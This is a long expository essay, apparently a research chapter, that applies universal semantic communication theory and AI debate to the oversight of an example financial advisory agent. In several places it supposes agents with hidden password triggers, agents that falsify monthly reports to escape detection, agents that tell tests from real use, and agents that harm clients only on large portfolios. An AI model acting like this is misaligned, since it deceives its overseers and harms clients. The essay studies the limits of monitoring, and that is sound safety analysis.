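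That condition is demanding. Juba and Sudan admit that their notion of a possible language is "somewhat broad", and few people would design a helper that misleads anyone who does not start with 41 zeros. The theorem does not apply to an overseer who can exclude such systems. But an AI system with a secret trigger, like the ones Srivastava analysed, has much the same structure, because it behaves one way for users who know a particular string and another way for everyone else.

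Sudan also warns that the proof establishes only finitely many mistakes. The Alice with the 41 zeros, for example, is built to make Bob fail on one input, x. Bob may send longer messages on larger inputs, and the argument doesn't show that he gets those inputs wrong.

The theory also covers less extreme cases. Juba's 2010 MIT thesis, *Universal semantic communication*, represents different degrees of common background by different classes of possible partners.

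### A helper who only sometimes succeeds

In the first setting, Alice can answer every question about a problem that is very hard in the worst case. The 2007 draft also considers an Alice with only ordinary computing power who has collected some "wisdom" that lets her solve some instances Bob can't.

The problems here belong to MA, a version of NP in which the verifier may toss coins. A yes answer has a short *witness* that Bob can check, such as a tour that visits each point of a network once. Bob receives a series of networks drawn from some distribution and wants Alice to find tours for as many as possible.

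Bob can't reuse the earlier method. If Alice finds no tour, she may have overlooked one, and Bob can't verify that none exists. A single failure is therefore weak evidence about whether he has the right interpreter, so he has to judge each interpreter by how often it succeeds.

An interpreter in this setting consists of a function f that turns a network into a message to Alice and a function g that turns her reply into a proposed tour. Under Definition 3.1, Alice is helpful if some efficient f and g produce a correct tour with probability at least 1/p(n), where p is a polynomial and n is the length of the input. As before, this must hold after any earlier conversation.

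Bob goes through a list of triples, each containing an f, a g and a target success rate. He tries each triple on a batch of networks and keeps it if the share of proposed tours that are correct is at least half the target rate. Otherwise he moves on to the next triple. Alice's behaviour may change over time, so he continues testing the triple while he uses it, and drops it if it fails a later batch.

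Theorem 3.4 states that with any helpful Alice, Bob will almost certainly find witnesses for at least a fixed polynomial fraction of the networks, given enough of them. He only needs to remember his place on the list, a count of the batches, and the number of attempts and successes in the current batch.

The guaranteed success rate is low. If a suitable triple is N-th on the list and its target rate is 1/p, the proof sketched in the draft guarantees witnesses for a share of 1/(4(N + 1)²p²) of the instances. If that triple is tenth and its target rate is one half, the share is about one instance in 1,900. This is only a lower bound, so Bob could do much better in practice.

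This second setting is closer to an overseer's situation today, because AI systems also solve some instances of a problem and fail on others. Its most useful feature for oversight is that Bob checks every witness before accepting it. If Alice performs well on a thousand networks and then starts sending false tours, Bob gets fewer answers but no wrong ones, apart from the small error a randomized verifier may make. Again, this helps only with answers that come with a checkable witness.

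### What Bob has learned

At the end of the draft, Juba and Sudan consider what Alice and Bob can do if Alice is no more powerful than Bob. They suggest a game but don't prove a theorem about it. Bob sends Alice a function f that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and asks her to pick a random x, send him f(x) and then send x. He can't work out x from f(x), but once she sends x, he can easily compute f(x) and compare it with the value she sent first. If they match, Alice must have understood at least the instruction to compute f. Bob can try different phrasings of the request until one works.

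Juba and Sudan see this as a possible test of intelligence that, unlike Alan Turing's, doesn't require Alice to know English. The standard is low, though, because any machine that can run the functions it receives and toss coins would pass.

In the main setting, Bob's success shows that he gained something from the conversation if he couldn't have solved the problem alone. Nobody has proved that PSPACE contains problems that a randomized polynomial-time program can't solve. If it contains none, Bob "may be fooling himself" about having needed Alice, as Juba and Sudan put it.

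Even if Bob did need Alice, they caution that his success doesn't show that he has learned her language. The interpreter he finds only has to turn Hex positions into signals that Alice answers, and turn her answers into yes or no. It can ignore everything else she sends. Sudan's answer to whether Bob learns the language is "Formally No" and "Functionally Yes".

Juba and Sudan give the example of two speakers who have swapped "left" with "right" and "clockwise" with "counter-clockwise". As long as nothing they discuss reveals the swap, their conversation makes perfect sense to both. In the same way, the advisory firm could check thousands of its agent's fee calculations and still not know what the agent means by "low risk".

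## When a user can tell whether a goal is being achieved

Bob can use an Alice whose language he doesn't know because he can check her answers with an interactive proof. Goldreich and colleagues kept his method of trial and error but replaced the interactive proof with any test of whether the user's goal is being achieved, so their theory covers goals that don't involve hard computations. For example, a computer needs a printer to put ink on paper, even though the printer has much less computing power.

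### The world and the referee

A general theory needs a definition of success that doesn't mention any particular message, because the same message may produce a perfect page on one printer and gibberish on another. Goldreich and colleagues therefore define success by the effect on a third party, the *world*, which stands for everything outside the user and the server, including the paper, the office and other programs on the user's computer.

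Time is divided into rounds. In each round, the user, the server and the world each read the messages they have just received, update their internal state and send new messages to the other two. A *referee* is a mathematical function that classifies the run as a success or a failure based on the whole sequence of states that the world passes through. Nobody has to play the referee in practice, and the user may never learn the result.

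A *goal* consists of a referee and a set of possible behaviors of the world, and the user must succeed under every one of them. In the simplest printing goal, the world sends the user a new bit each round. The user can pass the bit to the printer in the next round, and the printer can print it in the round after. The referee compares each printed bit with the one the world sent two rounds earlier.

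Some goals cannot be achieved with any server. Suppose the world tosses a coin in every round without showing the result to the user or the server, and the referee checks whether the user has predicted it. The chance of n correct predictions in a row is 1/2ⁿ whatever the server does, because the server has no more information than the user. The goal becomes easy if the world shows each result to the server and the referee gives the user two rounds to report it, because the server then only has to pass the results on.

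### Goals that end and goals that don't

A goal is *one-shot* if the user works toward it once and then stops, as Bob does when he decides who can win from one Hex position. The referee looks only at the state of the world when the user stops. Juba (2013), in *Compatibility among Diversity*, gives the example of a user that has to move goods from one place to another by controlling a warehouse robot over a network.

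Other systems, such as networks and operating systems, have to keep running indefinitely. For these, Goldreich and colleagues focus on *compact* goals, in which repeated verdicts on the world's current state determine whether an endless run succeeds. Each verdict is 1 (fine), 0 (failing) or undecided. The run succeeds if the verdict is 0 only finitely many times and never stays undecided forever. For example, an office printer that receives one document after another succeeds if it prints all but finitely many of them correctly.

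The definition allows failures because a user that doesn't know the printer's format has to guess, and a wrong guess spoils a page. If the user waited until it was certain of the format, it would never print anything.

### Safe and viable sensing

As before, a server is helpful if at least one user strategy achieves the goal with it from every state in which the server and the world might start. Whether a universal user exists for a class of helpful servers can depend on a single bit of feedback.

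Suppose one printer prints each bit as it receives it and another prints the opposite. Both are helpful, since a user that knows which printer it has can send the bits unchanged or flipped. But if the user never finds out what was printed, it can't tell the two printers apart, and any bit it sends comes out wrong on one of them. In an endless run, at least one printer makes infinitely many mistakes, so no user strategy works with both.

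Now suppose the user receives feedback from the world on whether the last bit was printed correctly. The user can then succeed with either printer by sending the bits unchanged until one comes out wrong and flipping all later ones. Goldreich and colleagues compare the two printers to real ones that expect different file formats, such as PostScript and PDF.

A *sensing function* is a test of this kind. It looks at what the user has seen so far and returns either 1 (all is well) or 0 (an alarm), and the user must be able to compute it. To be useful, it needs two properties:

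- It is *safe* if it raises infinitely many alarms whenever the run fails.
- It is *viable* with a given server if it raises only finitely many alarms when the user works with that server.

Safety and viability must both hold with probability 1 and from every starting state. "Safe" here does not describe whether an AI system is dangerous. A user whose sensing function has both properties achieves the goal with that server, because safety ensures that a failing run would raise infinitely many alarms, and viability rules that out.

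A test that always returns 1 is viable with every server, but it isn't safe because it never raises an alarm, even when the printer keeps spoiling pages. A test that always returns 0 is safe because it raises alarms in every failing run, but it raises just as many in successful runs, so it isn't viable with any server.

Sensing doesn't have to detect every success immediately. In Juba's warehouse, an obstacle may block the user's cameras from seeing the delivery point, so the goods can arrive without the user knowing. That is acceptable as long as the user can get confirmation, for example by moving the obstacle or having another robot report the delivery.

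An alarm also doesn't identify what went wrong. Juba and Vempala (2011), in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, contrast sensing with the failure detectors used in computer networks, which produce a tentative list of the faulty machines. A sensing function only indicates that the task is failing. When a print job fails, the printer may be broken, or the user may be sending it the wrong format.

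### Where the feedback comes from

The easiest case is when the world reports the running verdict to the user. It is almost as easy when the user can see the world's entire state and work out the verdict. In both cases the user doesn't need to see inside the server, and Goldreich and colleagues prove that a universal user exists for every class of helpful servers, provided that a program can list the user strategies these servers work with.

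If the world gives no feedback, the user can sometimes get it from the server. An interactive proof provides feedback for hard computations. If the user can reset the server before each question, a program checker does too, so the user can get help with any problem that has one. Such problems include the hardest ones solvable in exponential time, which most theorists believe have no interactive proofs. The user has to know the reset command in advance, and the same command has to work on every server in the class.

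Designers can also build feedback in. Juba considers devices that should keep working after the format of internet packets, the small units in which networks carry data, changes. The basic internet protocol never confirms that a packet has arrived or that the recipient has decoded it correctly, so a device cannot tell whether it is using the new format properly. Juba adds acknowledgements, which a widely used higher-level protocol already provides, and a short tag on each message, computed with a function that sender and recipient share. A wrongly decoded message almost never matches its tag. This assumes that a simple conversion program can turn the old format into the new one, because no tag of limited length could rule out every conceivable misreading.

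### Why trying and checking works

The main theorem of Goldreich and colleagues gives conditions under which a universal user exists for a class of servers. A program must be able to list candidate user strategies, each with its own sensing function and a *grace period*, a number of rounds in which the strategy may recover from earlier mistakes. The list must meet two conditions:

- Each strategy's sensing function is safe with every server in the class.
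- For every server in the class, the list contains a strategy whose sensing function is viable with that server and raises no alarms after the grace period.

Safety has to hold for the whole class because the user will try most strategies on the wrong server and needs to know when this happens. For example, a strategy for PostScript printers must raise an alarm on a printer that accepts only PDF. Viability has to hold for just one strategy per server.

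The universal user works through the list:

1. It runs the first strategy for its grace period and ignores any alarms.
2. It continues with the same strategy until the next alarm.
3. It then moves on to the next strategy, starting from whatever state the failed attempt has left behind.

This succeeds with any server in the class because the list contains a strategy whose sensing function is viable with that server. If the user reaches that strategy, the alarms stop after the grace period and the user never switches again. The user must therefore settle on that strategy or an earlier one. The sensing function of the strategy it settles on raises no alarms after the grace period. A safe sensing function would raise infinitely many alarms in a failing run, so the run succeeds.

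The proof also covers sensing functions that sometimes raise false alarms. Suppose the alarms stop after the grace period only with probability 2/3. The user might then abandon a good strategy because of a false alarm, so it retries every strategy repeatedly, in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each visit to a good strategy has at most a 1/3 chance of ending in a false alarm, so the chance that ten visits all end that way is at most 1 in 59,049.

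The user may make a great many errors before it settles on a strategy, and like Bob it may never understand the server.

For one-shot goals, the user has to stop at the right moment. *Brief Announcement* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011), a two-page summary of the theory, explains that the user instead runs the strategies in parallel, much as Bob does with his interpreters, and uses sensing to decide when to stop. Safety is defined more strictly here. Except with negligible probability, the sensing function may return 1 at the end only if the referee is satisfied. The user often ends the session by sending the world an answer, so the sensing function has to predict the referee's verdict before the answer is sent.

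### Succeeding without knowing it

Sensing is necessary as well as sufficient for one-shot goals, because the rule a universal user follows to decide when to stop is itself a sensing function. The rule is safe because the user almost never stops before achieving the goal, and viable because the user does stop with every server in the set. Juba therefore states that one user strategy works with a whole set of servers if and only if some sensing function is safe for the set and viable with each server in it.

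The equivalence does not hold for unending goals. Suppose that in each session the user receives a text, and the goal is for the printer to produce at least one correct copy before the session ends. The user gets no feedback. In the first session, the user sends the text to the printer in the first format on its list, in the second session it uses the first two formats, and so on. If the printer accepts the tenth format, every session from the tenth onward includes a correct copy, provided that the earlier attempts don't jam the printer. The user never learns which copy is correct, or whether any is.

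A safe and viable sensing function exists here, but only trivially. The user eventually succeeds with every printer in the class, so a test that always returns 1 never misses a failing run. The test would be useless with a printer that had no ink, because it would still return 1.

Juba points out that the example works only because the goal demands so little: it allows any finite number of sessions to fail. Sensing is still useful for unending goals, because a test that detects failure within a known time lets the designer limit the number of failures. The advisory firm could use the no-feedback method to warn a client whose language it didn't know, by sending the warning in ten languages, but it couldn't make ten versions of a payment and count on one being right.

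### A test for helpful servers must also withstand hostile ones

Goldreich and colleagues show in Theorem 4.26 that, if the class of helpful servers is rich enough, a sensing function that is strongly safe with all of them is strongly safe with every server, including useless and hostile ones. Under that condition, even if a user is certain that its printer is helpful and lacks only the right format, requiring strong safety only with helpful printers is no weaker than requiring it with all printers.

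Strong safety adds a time limit B and an error probability ε. When the running verdict shows a failure, with probability at least 1 − ε, either an alarm follows within B rounds or the whole run contains at most B errors. The class of servers is rich enough if it includes every server that is helpful to some version of the user that adds a fixed prefix to each message. If the sensing function is strongly safe with error ε for every server in the class, it is strongly safe with error 2ε for every server. For example, a test that misses at most 1% of failures with helpful servers misses at most 2% with any server.

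The proof assumes the opposite and builds a helpful server that deceives the user:

1. Suppose that some hostile server makes the run fail without an alarm in time, with probability above 2ε.
2. A failure of this kind shows up after finitely many rounds. There is therefore some number of rounds, say 500, within which it has shown up with probability at least 1.5ε.
3. The user's messages in those 500 rounds are almost certainly below some maximum length. Suppose that they have at most 40 symbols, and that the probability of a missed failure under this restriction is still above ε.
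4. Now build a hybrid server. It treats any message of up to 40 symbols exactly as the hostile server would. If a message is longer, it removes the first 41 symbols and responds to the rest as a helpful server would.

The hybrid is helpful because a user that starts every message with 40 zeros and a one always reaches the helpful part. By assumption, the sensing function should therefore miss a failure with probability at most ε when the user talks to the hybrid. But the original user doesn't add the prefix, so in the cases counted in step 3 it sees exactly what the hostile server would have shown it. The sensing function then misses the failure with probability above ε, which contradicts the assumption.

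This is the same device as the Alice who helps only those who begin with 41 zeros, applied to any compact goal. It doesn't make a weak test stronger, because if a hostile server can fool a test badly enough, some helpful server can too, and the test was never safe for the whole class of helpful servers.

Juba reports the corresponding theorem for one-shot goals and combines it with the equivalence between sensing and universal users. Together, these results imply that a user that works with every helpful server must have a test that withstands adversaries, even if nobody expects to meet one. He infers that designers who want this much compatibility for goals that involve processing information will need techniques from cryptography, such as the tags on his network packets.

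As before, the result doesn't apply to a user that can rule out such servers. For example, a user whose printer comes from one of three known manufacturers can rely on a test that a hostile printer would easily fool.

### From printers to AI agents

Applying this theory to the advisory firm is still an inference. Goldreich and colleagues present their universal strategies as proof that such strategies are possible, and don't recommend using them in practice. *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022), a survey of later work, credits the model with laying the foundation for modern goal-oriented communication, but concludes that the theory can guide the design only of simple systems, such as a server communicating with a printer.

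The firm is the user, the agent is the server, and the world consists of the clients, their accounts and the payment system. Suppose the goal is that every portfolio is within its risk limit at the end of each month. The running verdict is undecided during the month and becomes 1 or 0 on the last day. The firm can compute it from the records of the bank that holds the assets, without the agent's weights or code. This test is safe whatever the agent does, as long as the agent can't alter the records and the firm calculates the risk correctly.

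A test based on the agent's own monthly reports would be much weaker, because a dishonest agent could falsify them to keep the test from signalling failure. By the reasoning behind Theorem 4.26, dealing only with honest developers would help only if the firm could also exclude agents that would serve somebody well but give false reports to anyone who addresses them in the wrong way. A successful trial on a few cooperative agents wouldn't show that the firm had excluded them, since the theorem assumes that the test is safe with every agent in the class.

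A perfect test of the risk limit checks only the risk limit. An agent could keep every portfolio within its limit and sell the clients' data, and the verdict would still be 1 every month. The model allows for a stricter referee. Goldreich and colleagues maintain that a referee can express any goal of communication, and even what happens inside the server can count if the server's state becomes part of the world. Adding data leaks to the referee's criteria is easy, but the firm would then need a sensing function for them, which is harder to find because a leak may leave no trace in anything the firm can observe.

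Tolerating finitely many failures is also less acceptable for an agent than for a printer. If the agent breached the limits every month for a century and complied from then on, it would still achieve the compact goal. Strong sensing can bound the number of failures, but a client could still lose their savings in a single failed month.

Some failures can't be undone. The summary by Goldreich and colleagues restricts the theory to "forgiving" goals, in which every finite history can still continue to a success. The goal of never making an unauthorised transfer isn't forgiving. The firm could state it as a compact goal by having the world record the first violation and setting the verdict to 0 from then on. But a helpful server must allow success from every state, and no strategy can succeed from a state where a violation is already recorded. No agent would therefore count as helpful, and the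 theorem would provide no guarantee.

Trial and error makes this worse, because a universal user tries strategies precisely when it doesn't know what they will do. Goldreich and colleagues defend acting on a guess by arguing that a false hypothesis causes only bounded damage. For a printer, the damage is some wasted paper, but a list of all possible instructions to a financial agent includes many that would empty an account. Juba's example of incompatibility is the Mars Climate Orbiter, which failed because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric. An alarm after the failure would have satisfied the definition of safe sensing without saving the spacecraft.

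The theory allows a weaker requirement, that the user succeed only from a chosen set of starting states. The firm could choose the states in which no unauthorised transfer has occurred, but then every attempt, including the unsuccessful ones, has to stay within that set. The firm could arrange this by letting the agent only propose transfers and releasing each one after a check. The check then has to be right before any transfer is made, as in a one-shot goal. Bob similarly keeps his guess to himself until the proof succeeds.

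The firm could also let the agent practise on simulated clients. Goldreich and colleagues study such *exploration sessions*, which a user runs only to test whether its current strategy works. In their proof, the user resets the server before every session, and the server cannot tell trial sessions from real ones. An AI agent may be able to tell them apart even if it remembers nothing, because the models that Li and colleagues studied could often distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use.

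The main theory also assumes the server has no goals of its own. In a February 2009 draft, Juba and Sudan proposed that parties can communicate without a common language if their goals are verifiable and compatible. An extension in the 2011 theory gives each party its own goal and its own sensing function. Both can succeed if each uses a universal strategy for its own goal and that strategy is also helpful to the other. Goldreich and colleagues leave open which classes of strategies allow this. If an agent's goal conflicts with the firm's, the firm may still be able to detect through sensing that it is failing, but the list may contain no strategy that would work.

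## The cost of not knowing which system one faces

A universal user tries a list of strategies until one works, so the time it takes depends on how far down the list that strategy is. Goldreich and colleagues prove that a user can't avoid most of this delay if it has to work with every helpful server. Their proof uses servers that respond only to messages beginning with a password.

### An unknown string of L bits

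A helpful printer can be protected with a string x of L bits. The protected version checks whether each message starts with x. If it does, the printer removes x and treats the rest as the original would. Otherwise it sends nothing and its state doesn't change.

A user that knows x can use any strategy that works with the original printer by putting x in front of every message, and it will make exactly as many errors as it would with the original. Each of the 2ᴸ protected printers is therefore as helpful as the unprotected one, so a universal user has to work with all of them.

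A user that doesn't know x has to search for it. Theorem 4.25 applies to goals that no user can achieve with a silent server, which Goldreich and colleagues call nontrivial. For every user strategy, there is some x with which the user makes at least 2^((L−3)/2) errors. The proof is easiest when every failed round counts as an error:

1. Choose x at random. The user sends the printer one message per round, so it tries at most one string of L bits per round. Its chance of finding x within m rounds is at most m/2ᴸ.
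2. Until the user finds x, it sees exactly what it would see with a printer that never responds, and every round is an error.
3. Let m be 2^(L−1), half the number of strings. With probability at least 1/2, the user makes at least 2^(L−1) errors, so its expected number of errors is at least 2^(L−2).
4. This is an average over all x, so at least one x causes 2^(L−2) errors or more.

In general, an undecided verdict counts as an error only if it lasts too long. If the referee gives verdicts less and less often, m failed rounds may contain only about √m errors. The proof then gives 2^((L−3)/2), half the square root of 2^(L−1).

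| Length of the string | Number of strings | Minimum errors if every failed round counts | Minimum errors in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 262,144 | about 362 |
| 40 bits | about 1.1 × 10¹² | about 2.7 × 10¹¹ | about 371,000 |

A 40-bit string is only five characters of ordinary text, but trying half of all such strings at a thousand messages a second takes more than 17 years. More computing power doesn't reduce the number of attempts, because the silent printer gives the user no information from which to calculate x.

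Most strings take many rounds to find. After 262,144 rounds, a user has tried at most a quarter of the 20-bit strings, so at least three quarters of the protected printers are still silent.

Going through the list is therefore close to the best a universal user can do. If the sensing functions make no mistakes and the i-th strategy works, Goldreich and colleagues' universal user makes at most 2Bᵢ + 4(B₁ + ... + Bᵢ₋₁) errors. Here Bⱼ is the number of rounds that strategy j's sensing function needs to settle with a suitable server or to detect failure with an unsuitable one. If every Bⱼ is 1 and the list has one strategy for each 20-bit string, the maximum is about 4.2 million errors, 16 times the minimum in the table. If each failure takes 30 rounds to detect, the maximum is 30 times higher.

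Real protocols contain such passwords too. Juba calls them "magic strings", which a user has to put at the start of its first message so that the server recognises the protocol. By extension, an overseer who tests what an AI system can do may also have to search for such a string. If the advisory firm's agent carried out a certain kind of transaction only after receiving an unknown 40-bit string, the firm would probably conclude that the agent couldn't do it.

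### The earlier bound on running time

The exponential growth in Bob's running time is a similar limit. In their first draft, Juba and Sudan call it unavoidable if BPP differs from PSPACE. BPP is the class of problems that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an error probability of at most 1/3.

In their later work on compatible beliefs, Juba and Sudan state the result for an Alice protected by a password of m bits. Suppose that a universal Bob could judge Hex positions in time polynomial in the input length n, even when m grows faster than the logarithm of n. The number of possible passwords would then grow faster than any polynomial, so Bob would usually finish before he found the right one. He would have received only empty messages from Alice, which he could have produced himself. He could therefore judge the position alone, which would put every PSPACE problem in BPP.

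Theorem 4.25 doesn't need this assumption because it covers only goals known to require a server, such as printing, whereas for other goals Bob might turn out not to need Alice.

If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key, finding a way to translate Alice's messages may take more than polynomial time, even when Alice has only ordinary computing power.

### Trying likely strategies first

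The lower bounds apply to the worst server in a class. A user with some idea of which server it faces can first try the strategies most likely to work. There is no overhead if its first guess is right, and the user still eventually succeeds even if all its guesses are wrong. Goldreich and colleagues describe the universal strategy as a safeguard for users whose beliefs are wrong.

PostScript printers, for example, expect files to begin with "%!PS-Adobe", which is ten characters, or 80 bits. If every failed round counted as an error, a user that knew nothing about the required string would make at least 3 × 10²³ errors for at least one 80-bit string. A programmer who has seen a PostScript file would try the right string first.

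Moving one strategy up the list moves others down, so a good order for one set of servers may be a bad order for another. A user that knows its printer comes from one of three manufacturers can also shorten the list to three strategies.

In *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, Sudan gives the example of a tourist asking for directions in a city whose language he doesn't speak. Sudan knows of no universal way to correct a misunderstanding that is more efficient than trying every interpretation of the directions until one leads to the destination. But he points out that a sensible local would use very few words, such as "straight", "left" and "right". If there are four such words and the tourist knows their four meanings but not which word has which meaning, he has only 24 possible matches to try.

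Goldreich and colleagues conjecture that for some natural classes of servers, the number of errors could be proportional to the logarithm of the server's position on the list, instead of the position itself. For the millionth server, that would mean about 20 errors instead of a million. Each failure would then have to rule out about half the remaining strategies, whereas a wrong password rules out only one.

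### Servers designed for typical users

Juba and Sudan begin their work on compatible beliefs by asking why a server would require a password. If the designer wants to keep strangers out, the search for the password is meant to be long. But if the designer chose a string that any sensible user would try, the server was meant to be easy to use.

Two probability distributions over user strategies represent these expectations. Q describes the users the server's designer had in mind, and P describes the users our user thinks a typical server is made for. The agreement between them, α, is the sum over all strategies of the smaller of the two probabilities. Suppose the user expects format A with probability 80% and format B with probability 20%, while the designer had B in mind with probability 40% and format C with probability 60%. Only B appears in both distributions, so α is 0.2, the smaller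 of B's two probabilities.

The universal user draws strategies at random from P and tries each for a limited time. Suppose that strategies drawn from Q need 10 seconds on average. At most a tenth of them can need more than 100 seconds, or the average would be higher. P and Q share 20% of their probability, so at least 10% of the draws from P produce a strategy that works within 100 seconds. On average, the user needs no more than ten draws. It also spends time finding the right time limit, which it doesn't know in advance, and checking each answer with an interactive proof.

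Juba and Sudan prove that the expected total time is polynomial in the input length, 1/α and the time that the designer's typical users need. This bound no longer depends on the length of the list. But α can be tiny. If the server has a 20-bit password and the user considers all 20-bit strings equally likely, α is about one in a million, and the theorem guarantees nothing better than trying them all.

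The user can hedge between two theories of what is natural by giving each a probability of one half. This at most halves its agreement with the server and so slows the user down only by a constant factor. The designer can help by making the server work with many kinds of users. Juba and Sudan's example is the USB software on a laptop, which quickly identifies a new device as a printer or a memory stick and then follows the instructions for that type. They also construct a server that efficiently serves exponentially many kinds of users, each of which begins by describing the problem in which it will phrase its questions.

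The theory doesn't tell the user how to choose P. Juba and Sudan think this is as hard as deciding which languages are natural. The advisory firm may find the choice easy, since an honest developer designs an agent for customers much like the firm. But a developer who has hidden a trigger in the agent wants the firm's expectations to be wrong, so the firm can't count on high agreement in that case.

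Juba and Vempala show that some shared expectation of this kind is necessary. Suppose that, for any way of choosing strategies at random, the class contains a server with which the chosen strategy has at most probability ε of making progress within the time limit. Then a user following a fixed schedule needs at least 1/(3ε) attempts to have an even chance of making progress with each server, or 334 attempts if ε is one in a thousand. Adapting along the way helps little if the servers all look alike while the user is failing. They also point out that the method based on compatible beliefs gives no finite bound on errors when a goal has to be met indefinitely.

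### Learning from each failure

Juba and Vempala take a different approach for unending goals in which every round is a separate session. They assume that some simple strategy works, one that computes each reply from the latest incoming message alone, and that the sensing function evaluates each reply one round later. Under these assumptions, building a universal user for such goals is equivalent to online learning with a mistake bound, a standard problem in machine learning.

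In that problem, a learner receives an input, predicts the value of an unknown function from a known class, and finds out whether the prediction was right. It has a mistake bound m if it never makes more than m mistakes on any sequence of inputs. The learner becomes a user if incoming messages serve as its inputs, its predictions as replies, and the sensing function's results as feedback. The user then makes at most m + 1 errors, one more than the learner's bound, because the sensing function may miss an error once. Conversely, a user that works for all such goals, given only the sensing function's results, is a learner with a mistake bound.

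Designers can use this to decide which kinds of feedback are worth providing. Suppose the user receives strings of n bits and must encode each one so the server understands it. Each bit of the code is the remainder when the sum of certain input bits is divided by 2, but the user doesn't know which input bits go into which sum. If the user learns only whether the whole code was right, it can make at least (2ⁿ − 1)/2 errors in the worst case, because the same input might keep coming back and each failure would rule out only one possible code for it. For n = 20, that is more than 524,000 errors.

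Now suppose the sensing function also identifies one wrong bit whenever a code is wrong. Take n = 3, and suppose that the first bit of the code is the sum of the first and third input bits. The user guesses 0 whenever it can't work this bit out:

- For the input 100, the user guesses 0. The sensing function reports this bit as wrong, so the right value is 1.
- For the input 001, the user again guesses 0 and learns that the right value is 1.
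- The input 101 is the sum of the two earlier inputs, so the right value is 1 + 1, which leaves the remainder 0. The user gets this bit right without having seen the input before.

The user gets a bit wrong only when the input isn't a sum of earlier inputs on which it got that bit wrong. This can happen at most n times for each bit, so the user makes at most n² mistakes in total, or 400 for n = 20. Similarly, a payment system helps its users more if it reports which field of a request is wrong than if it only rejects the request.

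Juba and Vempala think a result on strategies with yes-or-no replies settles the conjecture. The user receives n numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight of about b bits, and replies "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. Each mistake rules out a region of possible weights. With known methods for choosing the next guess, the number of mistakes grows no faster than n²(b + log n), and the computing time per round stays polynomial.

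With n = 10 and b = 8, there are about 10³³ combinations of weights and threshold, a number whose base-2 logarithm is about 110. The result confirms a weaker version of the conjecture, because n²(b + log n) is polynomial in this logarithm but not proportional to it. The textbook halving algorithm does keep the errors to about 110. It gives the reply that most of the remaining strategies would give, so every mistake rules out at least half of them. However, it has to count the replies of up to 10³³ strategies in each round.

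Juba and Vempala's approach is limited to very short messages when feedback reports only success or failure. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient universal user exists even for most natural classes of strategies with yes-or-no replies. They therefore recommend finding out what richer feedback a goal offers and which strategies a user can learn from it. In 2013 Juba still described this approach and the one based on compatible beliefs as works in progress.

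### Resetting the server and practising on small cases

Goldreich and colleagues also reduce the harm from each wrong guess. A failed attempt can leave the server in a state that spoils later attempts, but if the user can reset the server, the damage lasts only until the reset.

Resetting also makes exploration sessions informative, because a freshly reset server behaves in them as it would in a real session. If a strategy fails with a server, there is a smallest case on which it fails. The user can look for a small failing case during exploration instead of waiting to fail on a large real one. After each real session, the user tries the possible small cases in order of size until exploration makes up about half of all rounds so far.

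The number of errors then no longer depends on the size of the real cases. In the simplest version of the proof, if the i-th strategy works and every earlier one fails on some case of size s or less, the user makes at most 2i errors for each possible case up to that size. There are about 2,000 strings of up to 10 bits, so if the third strategy works and the first two each fail on at least one of them, the user makes at most about 12,000 errors, whether the real inputs have a thousand bits or a million.

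The factor i remains, because with practice each wrong guess takes less effort, but the number of wrong guesses stays the same. Neither technique helps against passwords. A protected printer ignores wrong messages and stays in the same state, so every attempt already starts afresh, and the user still has to try the strings one by one.

The advisory firm could apply the idea by giving its agent small simulated accounts before large real ones. This would quickly expose an agent that misreads the firm's instructions, since it would probably misread them for small accounts too. But small accounts won't expose an agent that steers clients toward a bad product only when a portfolio exceeds a million euros.

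## Debate between two AI systems before a weaker judge

A program can't test some of the advisory firm's questions. Nobody has a formula for whether a letter misleads a client, so an interactive proof can't settle that question, and the firm has no safe sensing function for it either. An employee can judge small points, such as whether one sentence of the letter contradicts one line of a fund's prospectus. But a recommendation may depend on thousands of such points, and the employee won't have time to find the one that matters.

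In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems debate before a human judge. Both systems receive a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which gave the most true, useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, and developers would train both systems to win.

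### One path through a tree of arguments

Suppose a *proposer* claims that a bond fund suits a client who will need her money in two years, and a *critic* disputes this. Each has only two possible statements, and the judge would rule as follows:

| Proposer's argument | Critic's reply | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| The fund has never had a losing year | It is only eight months old | Critic |
| The fund has never had a losing year | Its price could fall next month | Proposer |
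| Its bonds repay in full before she needs the money | It is only eight months old | Proposer |
| Its bonds repay in full before she needs the money | Its price could fall next month | Proposer |

A proposer that looks ahead won't mention the fund's record, because the critic has a winning reply. It will mention the repayment date, which wins against both replies. With optimal play, the proposer therefore wins exactly when some argument defeats every reply. The judge rules on only one row of the table, but can infer something about the others because a good critic chose the reply. If a poor critic answered the claim about losing years with a remark about next month's price, the judge could infer little about the other rows.

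The longer the debate, the more reading it saves the judge. If a debate has 60 statements and the debaters choose between two options for each, there are 2⁶⁰ possible debates, but the judge reads only one.

To connect debate with complexity theory, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time. H alone can settle the problems in P. If one system proposes a solution x and H checks it, they can settle the problems in NP. Adding a critic lets them settle whether there is an x such that H accepts for every reply y. Their Theorem 1 states that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge makes optimal play give the right answer, if the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question. This holds because every problem in PSPACE can be written as a series of conditions that alternate between "there is" and "for every".

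Interactive proofs with a single prover can also decide any problem in PSPACE, but the sum-check protocol they use requires the problem to be written as a formula. A debate judge only evaluates statements the debaters have made.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting primes. There are six primes up to 16. If the proposer claims there are seven, the debate could go like this:

1. The proposer splits its count into four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The critic disputes the upper half, which contains only 11 and 13.
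2. The proposer claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. The critic disputes the second figure.
3. The proposer claims one prime in 13 and 14 and one in 15 and 16. The critic again disputes the second figure.
4. The proposer has to name a prime and picks 15. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, so the critic wins.

For the numbers up to 2⁶⁰, the debate takes 60 splits, and the judge still only has to do simple addition and check whether one number is prime.

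A board game such as Go already resembles a debate before a weaker judge, since a novice who can count the score can tell which of two experts won. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that few problems are two-player games by default.

### What the theorem takes for granted

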